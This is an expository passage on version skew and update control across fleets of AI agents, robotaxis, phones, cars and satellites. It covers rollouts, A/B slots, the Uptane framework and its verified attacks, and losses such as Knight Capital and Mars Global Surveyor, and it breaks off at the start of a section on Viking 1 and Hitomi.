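# Version Skew and Update Control in Fleets of Deployed AI Agents

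## Fleets, versions and the ways copies fall out of step

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It may drive a taxi, edit code or deal with a bank's customers. Organisations usually run more than one copy of an agent, where a copy is one running instance or the software installed on one device. A robotaxi company puts the same driving software in thousands of cars, and the provider of a coding agent serves many sessions of it at once. All the deployed copies of one product or agent form its fleet, whoever owns the machines they run on. New versions reach these copies at different times, and some copies never receive them. This causes version skew, in which copies that belong to one fleet, or that have to work together, run different versions.

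Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States were running different software versions for part of November 2025. Some of the cars had been stopping for school buses and then driving on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. Waymo installed a repair in 3,067 cars, in increments, between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 12 citations that the company connects with the fault dates from 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, but the filing does not identify which release that car was running.

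There was no single answer that day to whether the Waymo agent waits for school buses, because the repaired cars were meant to wait and the others might not. "The agent" referred to at least two programs, and anyone who wanted to explain the citation had to find out which one was running in the car.

A rollout is the process of putting a new version on the copies of a fleet. Many operators run it as a staged release, giving the update to a growing share of the fleet with a check before each step. A rollback returns copies to an earlier version. Both take time, and the fleet runs a mix of versions until they finish. Web services are constantly in this state. Ostrow (2026), an OpenAI engineer, points out in *Escaping Version Skew* that rollouts are never instant and that services are always deploying at different versions. *Version Skew*, on the software blog Industrial Empathy, uses the term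 only for systems that depend on one another, such as a server that expects a field which older clients do not yet send. For agents, it is more useful to let the term cover any difference in version between copies, because a difference between two robotaxis can matter to a child getting off a bus even if the two never exchange a message.

### The parts of an agent release

For an ordinary program, a version is a label for one state of the code. An agent needs more than that. Its starting behaviour depends on a full set of parts, which together make up an agent release:

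- the model weights, the numbers that training produces;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of any request;
- the harness, the ordinary software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and keeps its history;
- the tools it can call, such as a search engine or a payment system;
- the settings, for instance how long the model reasons before it acts;
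- the permissions, which determine what it may do without asking.

Researchers divide agents into parts differently, but where they draw the lines matters less than whether the release record covers every part. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts the system prompt as part of the harness. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight components and want each release record to name the model that goes with them. They separate permissions from sandboxing (the technical boundary around what the agent's code can reach) because one can fail without the other. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files without leaving its sandbox. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, also lists prompts,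 tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a release baseline can include.

Together, the parts produce the agent's policy, the way it turns situations into actions. (A policy is different from the written rules an agent is meant to obey, and can break them.) Changing one part can alter the policy even if the others stay the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes that Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, within two months in 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users began reporting that the agent felt less intelligent. On 26 March it changed the harness to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course.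 On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and a later evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The company found that its API (the interface through which other programs call the models) and its inference layer were unaffected throughout.

Changing an agent's tools or permissions can also change what it does, even if its model stays the same. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a live-streaming sales agent whose skills and tools have their own version numbers, so its developers can add one without retraining the model. A tool that belongs to somebody else can change without any release by the agent's operator. Gertler and colleagues mention an attack that exploits this, in which a tool changes after the operator has vetted it but is still trusted. Waymo changed its cars' permissions in May 2026, restricting freeway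 driving after they had entered construction zones. It began installing the software remedy only on 16 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so the restriction alone changed what the cars did in the weeks before then.

The most careful measurement of how much difference a part other than the weights can make comes from a simulated bank. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases each and scored their actions against rules modelled on EU consumer law. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second instance of itself reviewed each action, and 82.1% when it had to look up the bank's manual by searching. Another model's score varied by only 1.9 points across all five harnesses, too little to count as a detectable effect. The contrast between models is only suggestive, because the statistical test for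 whether harness effects differ between them fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Gertler and colleagues cite a larger relative gap on a mobile-app benchmark, where the same model solved 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though the two runs did not have matched computing budgets.

Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared one Qwen model in two harnesses on 570 cases, counting a case as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. The totals differed by 16 cases, but the outcomes differed on 134, with 75 solved only in the first harness and 59 only in the second. Switching from the second harness to the first would have raised the overall score while breaking a working agent for any customer whose task was among the 59.

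Some of that disagreement is probably chance, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) raises this objection to harness comparisons in general, and finds real effects only in particular pairings of model and harness. These experiments also compare rival products, which usually differ more than two successive releases of one harness. But the same paper cites a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, and that most of the changes are to prompts, tools and context handling. Small differences can therefore add up between a copy that updates daily and one that has not updated since spring.

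A version number covers some of these parts but not others. In the tests for *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-editing work, fixing the harness version also fixed its default prompt templates, retry logic, tool descriptions and sampling parameters (which control how random the model's word choices are). However, someone can still change those defaults. Industrial Empathy notes that operators often release configuration separately from software, and more quickly, so two systems on exactly the same version can behave differently. Trial features that an operator switches on for some users have the same effect.

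### Three sources of difference

An unfinished rollout is the most common reason copies differ. The operator expects the mixture, knows roughly when it will end and often wants it, because a fault in the new version then reaches few copies at first. Waymo's school-bus repair took 13 days to reach every car, and its construction-zone repair took 14 days, when the fleet had grown to 3,871 cars. Sometimes the old version has to keep running because an update could disrupt work in progress. Anthropic's research agent runs long tasks, so its team kept old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually, according to Ge and colleagues.

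Copies that missed an update are more dangerous, because the operator may believe that the rollout is over. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital installed new order-routing code on seven of eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, an on-off switch that had once activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On seven servers the flag now started the new function. On the eighth it started the old one, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order. On 1 August 2012, that server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The software was not an AI agent. The new version worked correctly, but Knight wrongly assumed that all eight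 servers had it.

Industrial Empathy observes that some phone users turn off automatic updates. They may keep the first version of an app for as long as they have the app, so the resulting version skew has no fixed end.

Two copies of the same agent release can also diverge through use, as each collects its own memory, notes and user preferences. Huyut tested a mild form of this by giving the bank agent eighty harmless entries of customer history. Rule violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1% of episodes, a small but statistically significant increase, with no change to the model or the manual. Some agents also edit their own tools and configuration, so the harness can change in the middle of a run, as Gertler and colleagues stress. The result is behavioural divergence, a difference between the policies of two copies whether or not their version labels differ. Learned differences of this sort need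 separate treatment. Finishing a rollout does not remove them, so copies can behave differently even when they all have the latest release.

### Who can install the update

Whether an operator can end a mixture of versions, and how quickly, depends on who owns the fleet. Waymo's robotaxis are an operator-owned fleet, so the company knows what software each car has and can update them all without asking anybody. In both of its recall filings, Waymo said it had no owners to notify because it owned the cars itself. When it decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December 2025, every affected car had already had the repair for two weeks.

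Users own their private cars and self-hosted agents, and they decide when to update them. The maker can publish a new version, recommend it and warn about the old one, but it cannot assume that anyone has installed it. Delaying an update can be sensible. When the self-hosted agent OpenClaw reached version 2.0 in August 2026, the upgrade moved users' stored sessions into a new database, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises readers to make a backup first. An owner with months of work in those sessions has reason to wait, and the fleet will run a mix of versions for as long as enough owners do.

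A provider-hosted agent runs on the servers of the company that makes it, and customers reach it through an API or a website. The provider can replace the model or the prompt between two requests without customers installing anything. This makes skew easier to end, but it also means that a customer's agent can change without any action by the customer.

Many agents fall into more than one of these categories. Claude Code combines a program on the user's computer, which has its own version numbers, with a model on Anthropic's servers, and the user can override settings such as reasoning effort. Anthropic fixed the forgetting bug on 10 April in client version 2.1.101. A computer that stayed on an earlier affected version presumably still had the bug after that date, whatever happened on the servers. For an agent like this, it is more useful to ask who can update each part than who owns the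 whole agent.

### Measuring skew

The simplest measure of version skew is the share of copies on each version. In a fleet of 10,000 copies, with 9,000 on the current version, 800 on the previous one and 200 on older ones, the shares are 90%, 8% and 2%.

A single number makes it easier to follow skew over time or compare fleets. One that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species in a habitat also works for versions. If p is the share of copies on each version, the effective number of versions is 1/Σp², or 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the fleet above, the squares are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.8168, so the effective number is about 1.22. It is exactly 1 if every copy runs the same version, and 5 if the copies are divided equally among five versions. The sum of squares is also the chance that two copies picked at random run the same version, here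 about 82%. Where copies have to work together, the other 18% is a rough guide to how often copies on different versions will interact.

| Fleet | Shares | Effective number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout complete | 100% | 1.00 |
| Rollout nearly complete | 98%, 2% | 1.04 |
| Three versions, as above | 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.22 |
| Knight Capital's servers | 87.5%, 12.5% | 1.28 |
| Rollout at the halfway point | 50%, 50% | 2.00 |

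Squaring makes small shares almost vanish, but in a safety question the small share may matter most, because one old copy is enough to cause an accident. Knight's servers score 1.28, well below an ordinary rollout at its midpoint. A robotaxi fleet of 3,067 cars with 2% still on a faulty release scores 1.04, almost the same as a finished rollout, yet about 61 cars could still drive past a stopped school bus.

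The index also doesn't show which version holds which share. Its value is the same whether a 2% share is a canary group, the first copies to receive an update, closely watched by engineers, or 200 machines that everyone has forgotten. The value also depends on what the operator counts as a version. Counting only harness versions might give 1.22, while counting every combination of prompt, settings, permissions and accumulated memory could push the figure towards the number of copies in the fleet.

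## How a car or device installs an update and survives a failed one

During an installation, a device's storage holds parts of two versions, and a power cut could leave it with no complete version. Many phones and other devices avoid this by having two storage areas, called slots, for their system software. The device runs from one slot and writes the update into the other, so the complete old version stays in place until the new one has started successfully.

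The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* documents the method in detail for phones. Android now calls this form "legacy A/B", and ChromeOS uses the same approach. A device can also have more than two slots, according to *Android A/B updates* in the manual for U-Boot, a bootloader for embedded devices.

### One installation, step by step

The bootloader is the small program that starts first when a device powers on. It chooses a slot with the help of a few records. One record names the active slot, which the bootloader will try next. Each slot also has a "bootable" flag, for whether it holds a system complete enough to start, and a "successful" flag, for whether that system has actually started and worked. Suppose a phone is running from slot B, which leaves slot A spare. An installation then goes roughly as follows:

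1. The updater marks slot B as successful, if it isn't already, and slot A as unbootable.
2. It downloads the update's metadata, a short description of the pieces and how to assemble them, and checks the digital signature. A valid signature means that the update comes from whoever holds the maker's secret key and that nobody has altered it since.
3. It downloads the pieces and writes them to slot A. Android can write each piece as it arrives, so the phone needs only about 100 KiB of temporary space.
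4. It reads slot A back and compares its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, with the expected one.
5. If the update includes a post-installation program, the old system runs it. An error here makes the whole update fail.
6. The updater makes slot A the active slot.
7. The phone restarts, and the bootloader tries slot A.
8. The new system checks itself. If it passes, it marks slot A as successful, which commits the update. If slot A never gets that far in several attempts, the bootloader marks it unbootable and returns to slot B.

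The phone can lose power at any of these points and still start afterwards.

| When the power fails | What the records hold | What happens at the next start |
|---|---|---|
| While downloading or writing | B active and successful, A unbootable | The old version starts from B, and the updater can try again |
| After writing, before the switch | The same | The old version starts from B |
| After the switch, before the restart | A active but not yet successful, B successful | The bootloader tries A and returns to B if every attempt fails |
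| During the first start or the health check | The same | The bootloader tries A again while attempts remain, then B |
| After the commit | A active and successful | The new version starts from A |

The records take up only a few bytes, but a mistake in them can do as much harm as a damaged image (the file that holds a complete version of the software). If the active record still points to slot B, even a perfect image in slot A never runs. A slot that still has its bootable flag could also run a half-written image, so the updater sets the flags before it writes anything. Without a successful flag on slot B, the bootloader might stop trying B after a few failed starts and boot slot A, which by then would contain an incomplete image. The records also have to survive a power cut. A common precaution is to store them twice with a checksum and overwrite only one set at a time.

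The updater marks slot B as "successful" even if the phone's screen interface keeps crashing, because a system that can still fetch an update can still receive a repair. Only the running system may set this flag. The Android Open Source Project specifies that the bootloader should never set it, and the bootloader would have little basis for doing so, since it hands over control before the system has done any work.

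After the restart, Android checks only that the stored blocks match what the maker released. The check runs before most services start, so that none of them can make a change that would prevent a safe return to the previous version. (Going back raises separate problems for stored data and actions in the outside world.) The check can't detect faults that appear only in use. It would pass a robotaxi release that makes cars drive past stopped school buses, or an update like the one in October 2025 after which some Jeep hybrids lost power on the road, because every block would be intact. Two slots protect a device against software that fails to start, but an operator needs other methods to catch software that starts normally and then behaves badly.

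Falling back to the old slot also creates version skew that the owner may not notice. According to Android's documentation, the updater could tell users when their phone has fallen back to the old version, but Google's own updater typically doesn't.

### Many control units in one car

A phone has one main system to update, but a car has many small computers, called electronic control units, which run its brakes, airbags, engine and other parts. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than 100 per vehicle. Some of these units have too little storage for a second slot. The standard published by Uptane, an open framework for vehicle updates, recommends that such a unit save a backup of its working image elsewhere, for instance on the car's main unit, before overwriting it. If the power fails during the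 overwriting, the unit has no complete image to run until the car restores the backup, so it makes sense to wait until the car is parked to install the update.

Even if every unit survives the update, the car can end up with incompatible software versions. Suppose new braking software needs a message that only the new steering software sends. If the brakes update and the steering doesn't, each unit may start normally and pass its own check, but the two won't work together. This is version skew inside a single vehicle, and it can be more urgent than skew between two cars because the units depend on one another from moment to moment.

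The obvious remedy is atomic installation, which means installing the whole bundle or none of it. Uptane's deployment guidance says the framework can't guarantee this because a hardware failure in one unit is enough to prevent it. The guidance suggests some partial solutions. The car can report the failure and stop, leaving the maker to send the owner to a garage. It can also retry up to a set limit, which suits units without room to keep an old version. If every unit has enough storage, a gateway unit can coordinate a two-phase commit, in which all the units prepare the new version and switch to it only after every unit has reported that it is ready. This works unless the gateway fails permanently or an attacker takes control of it.

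### Uptane's two repositories

Cars need stronger protection than a single signature on each update, because an attacker who stole the signing key could send software to every car in the fleet. The designers of Uptane, an update framework for cars, assume that somebody will eventually steal a key or break into a server, and divide authority so that one theft or break-in does limited damage. Uptane is becoming part of Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that Toyota, Honda and Ford use (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*).

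The maker runs two repositories. The Image repository holds the software that the maker and its suppliers have released. Its signed metadata lists each image's file name, size and hashes. The metadata should also list the hardware each image fits and a release counter, which the maker can raise with a new version. People update this repository fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important keys offline, where an attacker on the network can't reach them.

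The Director repository is an automated online service that decides which images each vehicle should install. It looks up the vehicle in a database, works out which images its units need and which images conflict, and signs instructions for that vehicle. Because it signs new instructions on demand, its keys have to be online, where they are easier to steal.

Each repository signs four kinds of metadata. Root metadata lists the keys to trust, and targets metadata describes the images. Snapshot metadata records the current version number of every targets file, so an attacker can't combine old files with new ones. Timestamp metadata identifies the latest snapshot. Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date.

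A control unit that performs full verification checks the metadata from both repositories and accepts an image only if both list it with the same length and hashes. An attacker who has stolen only the Director's keys can choose among genuine images but can't add malware to them. With only the Image repository's keys, an attacker can sign malware but can't direct a car to install it.

Full verification takes several signature checks, which is too much work for some slow or small chips. Uptane therefore allows partial verification, in which a unit checks only the Director's targets metadata. The car's main unit, the Primary, must always perform full verification and passes updates on to the other units, the Secondaries. This gives the Secondaries some protection, but an attacker already inside the car's internal network can bypass the Primary and send messages to a Secondary directly. If the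 attacker also has the Director's key for targets metadata, a Secondary that verifies partially will install whatever the attacker sends. Such a unit also has no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key, because it doesn't process the root metadata that would replace the key.

In a freeze attack, an attacker who can't forge metadata hides newer versions from a car by repeatedly sending it an old, properly signed set. Expiry dates limit how long this works, but only if the car's clock is roughly right. A clock that is far behind makes expired metadata look current, while one that is far ahead makes all metadata look expired, so the car can't update. The deployment guidance recommends authenticated network time and advises against GPS because the civilian signal is often spoofed. Secondaries without a secure clock take the time from the Primary.

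### The manifest and the half-installed bundle

To choose a compatible set of images, the Director needs a record of what is already installed on the car. Every control unit therefore signs a version report with its own key. The report gives the name, length and hashes of the installed image, the latest time the unit could verify, and any attack it has detected. It also includes a number that changes with each update cycle, so that nobody can submit the same report twice. The Primary gathers the reports into a vehicle version manifest, signs it and sends it to the Director. The Director should check that every unit in its database appears in the manifest and that all the signatures are valid.

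The reports contain hashes, so the Director can identify the file each unit has, as well as the intended version. Similar reports from Knight Capital's eight servers would have shown, before trading opened, that one server had a file with a different hash.

If a manifest shows the new image on one unit and the old image on another, the Director can see that the car installed only part of the bundle. A missing manifest is harder to interpret. Suppose units B and C have both confirmed version 1. The Director sends version 2 to both and hears nothing back. The car may have installed everything, nothing, or only half:

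| Unit B | Unit C | Is it safe to send version 3 to both? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, B might stay on 1 while C moves to 3 |
| 1 | 2 | No, for the same reason |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |

The answers assume that version 1 on B conflicts with version 3 on C, and that no other pair conflicts. The Director can't tell which row applies. Uptane recommends holding back version 3 until a manifest confirms that both units have version 2, and alerting the maker if the car can't be updated. A fleet can therefore contain cars that stay on an old version because the Director withholds updates as a precaution. These cars fall further behind with each release until somebody restores contact.

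Repairs also complicate the inventory, because a replacement unit has a different key even if it is the same model, and the Director may treat the change as an attack. The guidance recommends a separate channel through which authorised mechanics report the replacement. If a garage skips this step, the maker's record of the car may become inaccurate.

### Why security makes it harder to go back

If version 6 of a car's software fixes a security hole in version 5, an attacker may try to make the car reinstall version 5, which still has the maker's valid signature. A control unit can't always distinguish this rollback attack from the maker's own attempt to withdraw a faulty version 6.

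By default, a unit running Uptane rejects any metadata file whose version number is lower than that of the file it already has, which stops an attacker from replaying old instructions. It also rejects any image whose release counter is lower than the previous image's. This second check matters if an attacker has stolen the Director's keys and can sign new instructions that point to old software.

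Counters like these can also stop the spare slot from working as a backup. In May 2026 Google released an update for some Pixel phones that prevents them from starting older, vulnerable versions of the bootloader. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that after the update the inactive slot still contains one of those older bootloaders. If the owner then overwrites the active slot with a build that fails to start, the phone falls back to the inactive slot, but that fails too and, as 9to5Google reported, the phone ends up unbootable.

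Droid Life's *Google Issues Warning for May 2026 Pixel 10 Update* (2026) says most owners need not worry, since the warning concerns people who install software manually. An ordinary update writes only to the spare slot, where it replaces the old bootloader with a current one. Google's remedy for people who install manually is to install the full May update again after the first successful start, so that both slots hold a version the phone will accept. If any device with two slots raised its rollback counter before the health check, a failed update would leave it no version to return to.

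A car maker that wants to return to older software has to make the old image acceptable again. Suppose version 5 has release counter 11, version 6 has counter 12, and version 6 turns out to have a braking fault. It isn't enough for the Director to point to version 5, because units on version 6 will reject counter 11. The maker can proceed like this:

1. Staff use the offline keys to sign new targets metadata for the Image repository. It lists the unchanged file of version 5, now with counter 12 or higher.
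2. They give the new metadata file a higher version number than the last one and update the snapshot and timestamp metadata to match.
3. The Director signs instructions for the affected cars with the same file and counter.
4. Each unit finds that the metadata is newer, the counter is no lower than before and the hashes match, so it installs version 5.
5. The next manifest confirms which units have changed.

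The older software now carries newer metadata, so an operator who sorted the fleet by release counter could mistake version 5 for the latest release. Only the hash or the original version name would show otherwise. Going back to version 5 also reopens any security holes that version 6 had closed. The maker has to judge whether the braking fault or the old holes are more dangerous, or whether it can safely wait and roll forward to a repaired version 7.

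Fetching offline keys takes time in an emergency. A maker could avoid the delay by never raising the counters, because units would then accept any compatible image the Director chose. Uptane's guidance advises against this because a thief with the Director's keys could also make units accept any compatible image. It recommends raising the counter when it is critical that units never return to an earlier image, for example after closing a known security hole. Releases that differ only in ordinary features can share a counter, so the maker can move between them without the offline keys.

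Makers can further limit rollback attacks by deleting obsolete images from the metadata, but this can prevent cars that have been out of contact from updating. If a unit has to install version B before it can move from A to C, and the maker has removed B, the unit can't get to C. Makers with many long-absent cars in their fleets therefore have a reason to keep old software available, even though an attacker may want to use it.

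### What formal verification found in Uptane

Lorch and colleagues mathematically tested whether the design of Uptane 2.1 guarantees eight properties under each of nine threat models. For example, units should never install an older image and should always have a compatible set. The threat models range from no attacker to one who has stolen keys from both repositories. The researchers used a program called Tamarin to work out which messages an attacker could forge or replay on each connection. They then used another, Kind 2, to search for any sequence of steps that would break a property. The search reached an answer in 69 of the 72 combinations of property and threat model.

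All eight properties held when there was no attacker. With attackers, the team found eleven vulnerabilities. Five were already known, and Uptane's standards body confirmed the six new ones. The team focused on Secondaries that perform only partial verification, so the results reflect the weakest configuration Uptane permits.

Several attacks on Uptane require fewer keys than earlier work had assumed. Earlier work held that a freeze attack required stolen keys from both repositories. Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker with no keys could carry one out by replaying old metadata and blocking the messages that tell a unit the time. Uptane's documents were unclear about how to handle a missing time message: in one passage the Primary continues with the old time, and in another every unit aborts. Installing malware on a partially verifying Secondary required only the Director's keys and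 access to the car's internal network, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker also needed keys from the Image repository.

Two of the new attacks concern the manifest. The changing number in each report prevents anyone from submitting it twice, but an attacker can intercept a manifest before it arrives and deliver it later. The Director has not received that number before, so it accepts the authentic but outdated inventory and plans the next update from it. Someone inside the car's network can do the same with a single unit's report, because the Primary signs the manifest without checking the reports in it.

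Lorch and colleagues say that Uptane 2.1 addressed both manifest attacks, but that the freeze attack was still an open issue when they published. The reports contain a time that can help expose a stale one. However, according to its change log, version 2.1 changed the Director's check of this time from a requirement to a recommendation, so some car makers may not perform it.

Leaving out optional features can also allow rollback attacks. If a maker omits release counters and does not raise the version numbers of its metadata, an attacker without any stolen keys can reinstall old software. Lorch and colleagues point out that a maker might do this innocently, for example to switch freely between two images it considers equivalent.

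The analysis covers a model of one Primary and two Secondaries, far fewer units than a real car has. The team knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test, and a particular maker's system could be safer or weaker than the written design. Hagen and colleagues provide some evidence for weaker ones, describing experiments on a hardware testbed in which freeze attacks became possible when an implementation left out the expiry checks.

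Hagen and colleagues used a different tool to verify a rival framework, UniSUF. Their proofs cover the origin and integrity of updates and protection against reverting to obsolete versions. UniSUF also aims for every update process to end eventually, "regardless of success or error". Hagen and colleagues argue from the design that it meets this goal, but they did not prove it by machine. An update that ends in an error satisfies the goal even if the car then fails to start.

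## Updating satellites that cannot be reached by hand

A satellite's operator can reach it only by radio, so any repair has to travel over the same link as the faulty update. If the update has disabled the radio, the antenna or the power supply, the operator may have no way to send a repair, whereas a car that won't start after an update can be towed to a garage.

Operators long dealt with this risk by rarely updating their satellites. Paul (2025) writes in *A Method for Rapid Autonomous Deployment of Software Updates to Satellite Constellations* that a traditional satellite receives a handful of updates in ten years or more. Paul's company, Lynk Global, runs five satellites that connect directly to phones and updates them about once a week.

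A satellite in low orbit typically comes within range of its ground station four to six times a day, for about ten minutes each time. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual uplink speed as tens to a few hundred kilobits per second. Radiation can also flip bits in the satellite's memory, corrupting software that arrived intact. On Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, programs keep the values they must remember in a carefully managed part of memory that several onboard computers share. According to Stack Overflow's *Network protocols in orbit* (2021), this is meant to stop a computer with a flipped bit from continuing alone with a wrong value.

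Heat can limit a satellite's computers more than radiation does. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes ordinary computers without special radiation protection that ran for months on a satellite about 490 km up. They showed no radiation errors, but overheating ended their tasks twice. An operator therefore needs to schedule an installation when the satellite is in range, has enough power and is cool enough.

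### Why an upload takes days

A 20 MB software image contains 160 million bits, which take 16,667 seconds, or about 4.6 hours, to send over a slow link of 9.6 kbit/s. That requires 28 passes of ten minutes each. With four to six passes a day, the upload takes five to seven days, even if every second of every pass carries data.

| What the operator sends | Link speed | Time on the link | Ten-minute passes | Elapsed time |
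|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB image | 9.6 kbit/s | 4.6 hours | 28 | 5–7 days |
| 20 MB image | 200 kbit/s | 13 minutes | 2 | Less than a day |
| Complete object-detection application, just under 1 GB | 200 kbit/s | 10.7 hours | 65 | About 2 weeks |
| Only the changes to that application, 49 KB | 200 kbit/s | 2 seconds | 1 | One pass |
| 4 GB of model weights | 200 kbit/s | 44 hours | 267 | 6–10 weeks |

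A constellation takes longer to update if its satellites share antennas. A hundred satellites that each need 4.6 hours would take more than 19 days of continuous use of a single antenna. More ground stations would shorten this, but the first satellites would still finish well before the last, and the fleet would run a mix of versions for days or weeks. The operator can shorten the mixed period by uploading the new version to every satellite before activating it on any of them. Paul describes a method that starts each installation at a chosen time. Choosing the same time for every satellite would reduce version skew but give up the protection of a staged release.

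Sending a patch, which contains only the changed parts, is usually quicker than sending the complete application. Wen and colleagues tested this on ten satellite applications. When about 10% of the code changed in the object-detection program in the table, the patch was 49 KB, while the changed files totaled 147 KB. Across all ten programs, their method cut transmission time by an average of 57% compared with sending just the changed files, which is a harder method to beat than sending the complete application.

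A patch works only on the version it was made for. If some satellites missed the previous update, the operator has to prepare a second patch for them or send the complete image, so existing skew makes the next update require more work or bandwidth.

Model weights are harder to send. *AI Infrastructure in Space* also describes running Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in orbit. Its weights take up 4 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the paper concludes that slow uplinks can't carry updates of this size, even as patches. An operator could change such a model's harness every week while its weights stayed as they were at launch.

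### Protection against a bad update

The last fallback is a protected factory image, a small version of the software that the maker stores before launch in memory that no later command can overwrite. It only has to keep the batteries charged, hold a safe position and listen for commands, so that the operator can send the full software again. A phone's spare slot does a similar job, but each update replaces one of the phone's two versions. The factory image never changes, so an update can't introduce a fault into it or fix one it already has. It also has to work on hardware that may have aged for ten years.

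Satellites also have a safe mode, in which they stop normal work and try only to maintain power, temperature and contact with the ground. A watchdog timer, which is a countdown that working software keeps restarting, often triggers the recovery. If the software hangs, the countdown runs out and the hardware restarts the computer, in some designs from the factory image.

Lynk uses a countdown for installations too. The installer backs up each file before overwriting it and records its progress in permanent storage, so it can undo a half-finished update after a power cut. The new program then tests itself and sends a code to a separate program on the satellite. If the code doesn't arrive in time, the satellite restores the old files without waiting for the ground. Wen and colleagues' system also restores the previous version automatically when an updated program ends with an error, which takes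 about 36 seconds. Like Android's check after a restart, the system doesn't detect software that runs normally but does its job badly. The updates in its trial made only harmless changes, such as adding comments and log messages, so the 100% success rate shows only that the system rebuilds files correctly.

Tests on the ground can find some of these faults before the upload. Lynk keeps "flatsats", exact copies of its satellites' hardware spread out on tables, one for each hardware generation. Engineers send a release to all of them over a simulated radio link and run automated tests of basic functions such as manoeuvring and communication. If the release passes, they watch it for another 24 hours before a member of the operations team approves it for the fleet.

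Operators often test an update first on old or partly broken satellites, because these would cost the least to lose. But a fault that affects only the newest hardware won't show up on them.

### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had no sister craft on which to test a change first. It had worked for ten years, longer than any other spacecraft sent to Mars, when NASA lost contact with it in November 2006. *Faulty Software May Have Doomed Mars Orbiter* reported an early explanation that an upload meant to synchronise two onboard processors had used two wrong memory addresses. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), an internal review board's preliminary report, supports this as the likely cause and explains how the processors came to differ.

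The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. One setting was the angle at which the main antenna should point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's safe mode. In September 2005, operators updated this angle on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but the team decided to correct it after a later readout of the full memory revealed it.

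In June 2006 the team sent the correction as a direct command to memory, but the addresses were wrong and the command overwrote two unrelated settings. One limited how far the solar arrays could turn, and the other controlled the antenna's direction in contingency mode. The spacecraft kept working for another five months because nothing it did in that time depended on either setting.

On 2 November a routine command turned the solar arrays away from the Sun to control the spacecraft's temperature. With the limit gone, one array ran against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software classified the array as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed one battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated. The power software responded to the heat as if the battery were overcharged and cut charging short on every orbit. The other battery couldn't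 carry the full load alone. Both were probably empty within 12 hours.

Controllers saw many alarms at the start of a 13-minute contact that day, but nothing in the data suggested immediate danger. Two hours later, they heard nothing from the spacecraft. The second damaged setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth, so they couldn't see or fix the power and temperature problems. NASA stopped trying to recover the spacecraft on 28 January 2007.

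The version difference was harmless, but the attempt to remove it probably destroyed the spacecraft. This is a reason to weigh the risk of correcting a known difference against the risk of leaving it alone, and to read memory back after every direct change. An earlier readout had shown a tiny mismatch between two angles, so another readout after June could have shown two badly wrong values.

A factory image would not have solved the whole problem, because the antenna angle needed occasional updates. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were too weak to catch the mistake. It also criticised the fault protection for putting the spacecraft in a position that was unsafe for a battery. NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget over the years. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

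### Viking 1 and Hitomi

Uploads from Earth also contributed to the loss of two other spacecraft. The Viking 1 lander had been on Mars since July 1976 and was still sending weather reports when a faulty command cut off communications on 11 November 1982, according to NASA. *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how the lab's engineers tried for several months to regain contact but failed. A report on NASA's deep-space radio network shows that planners had expected the mission to last until 1994.

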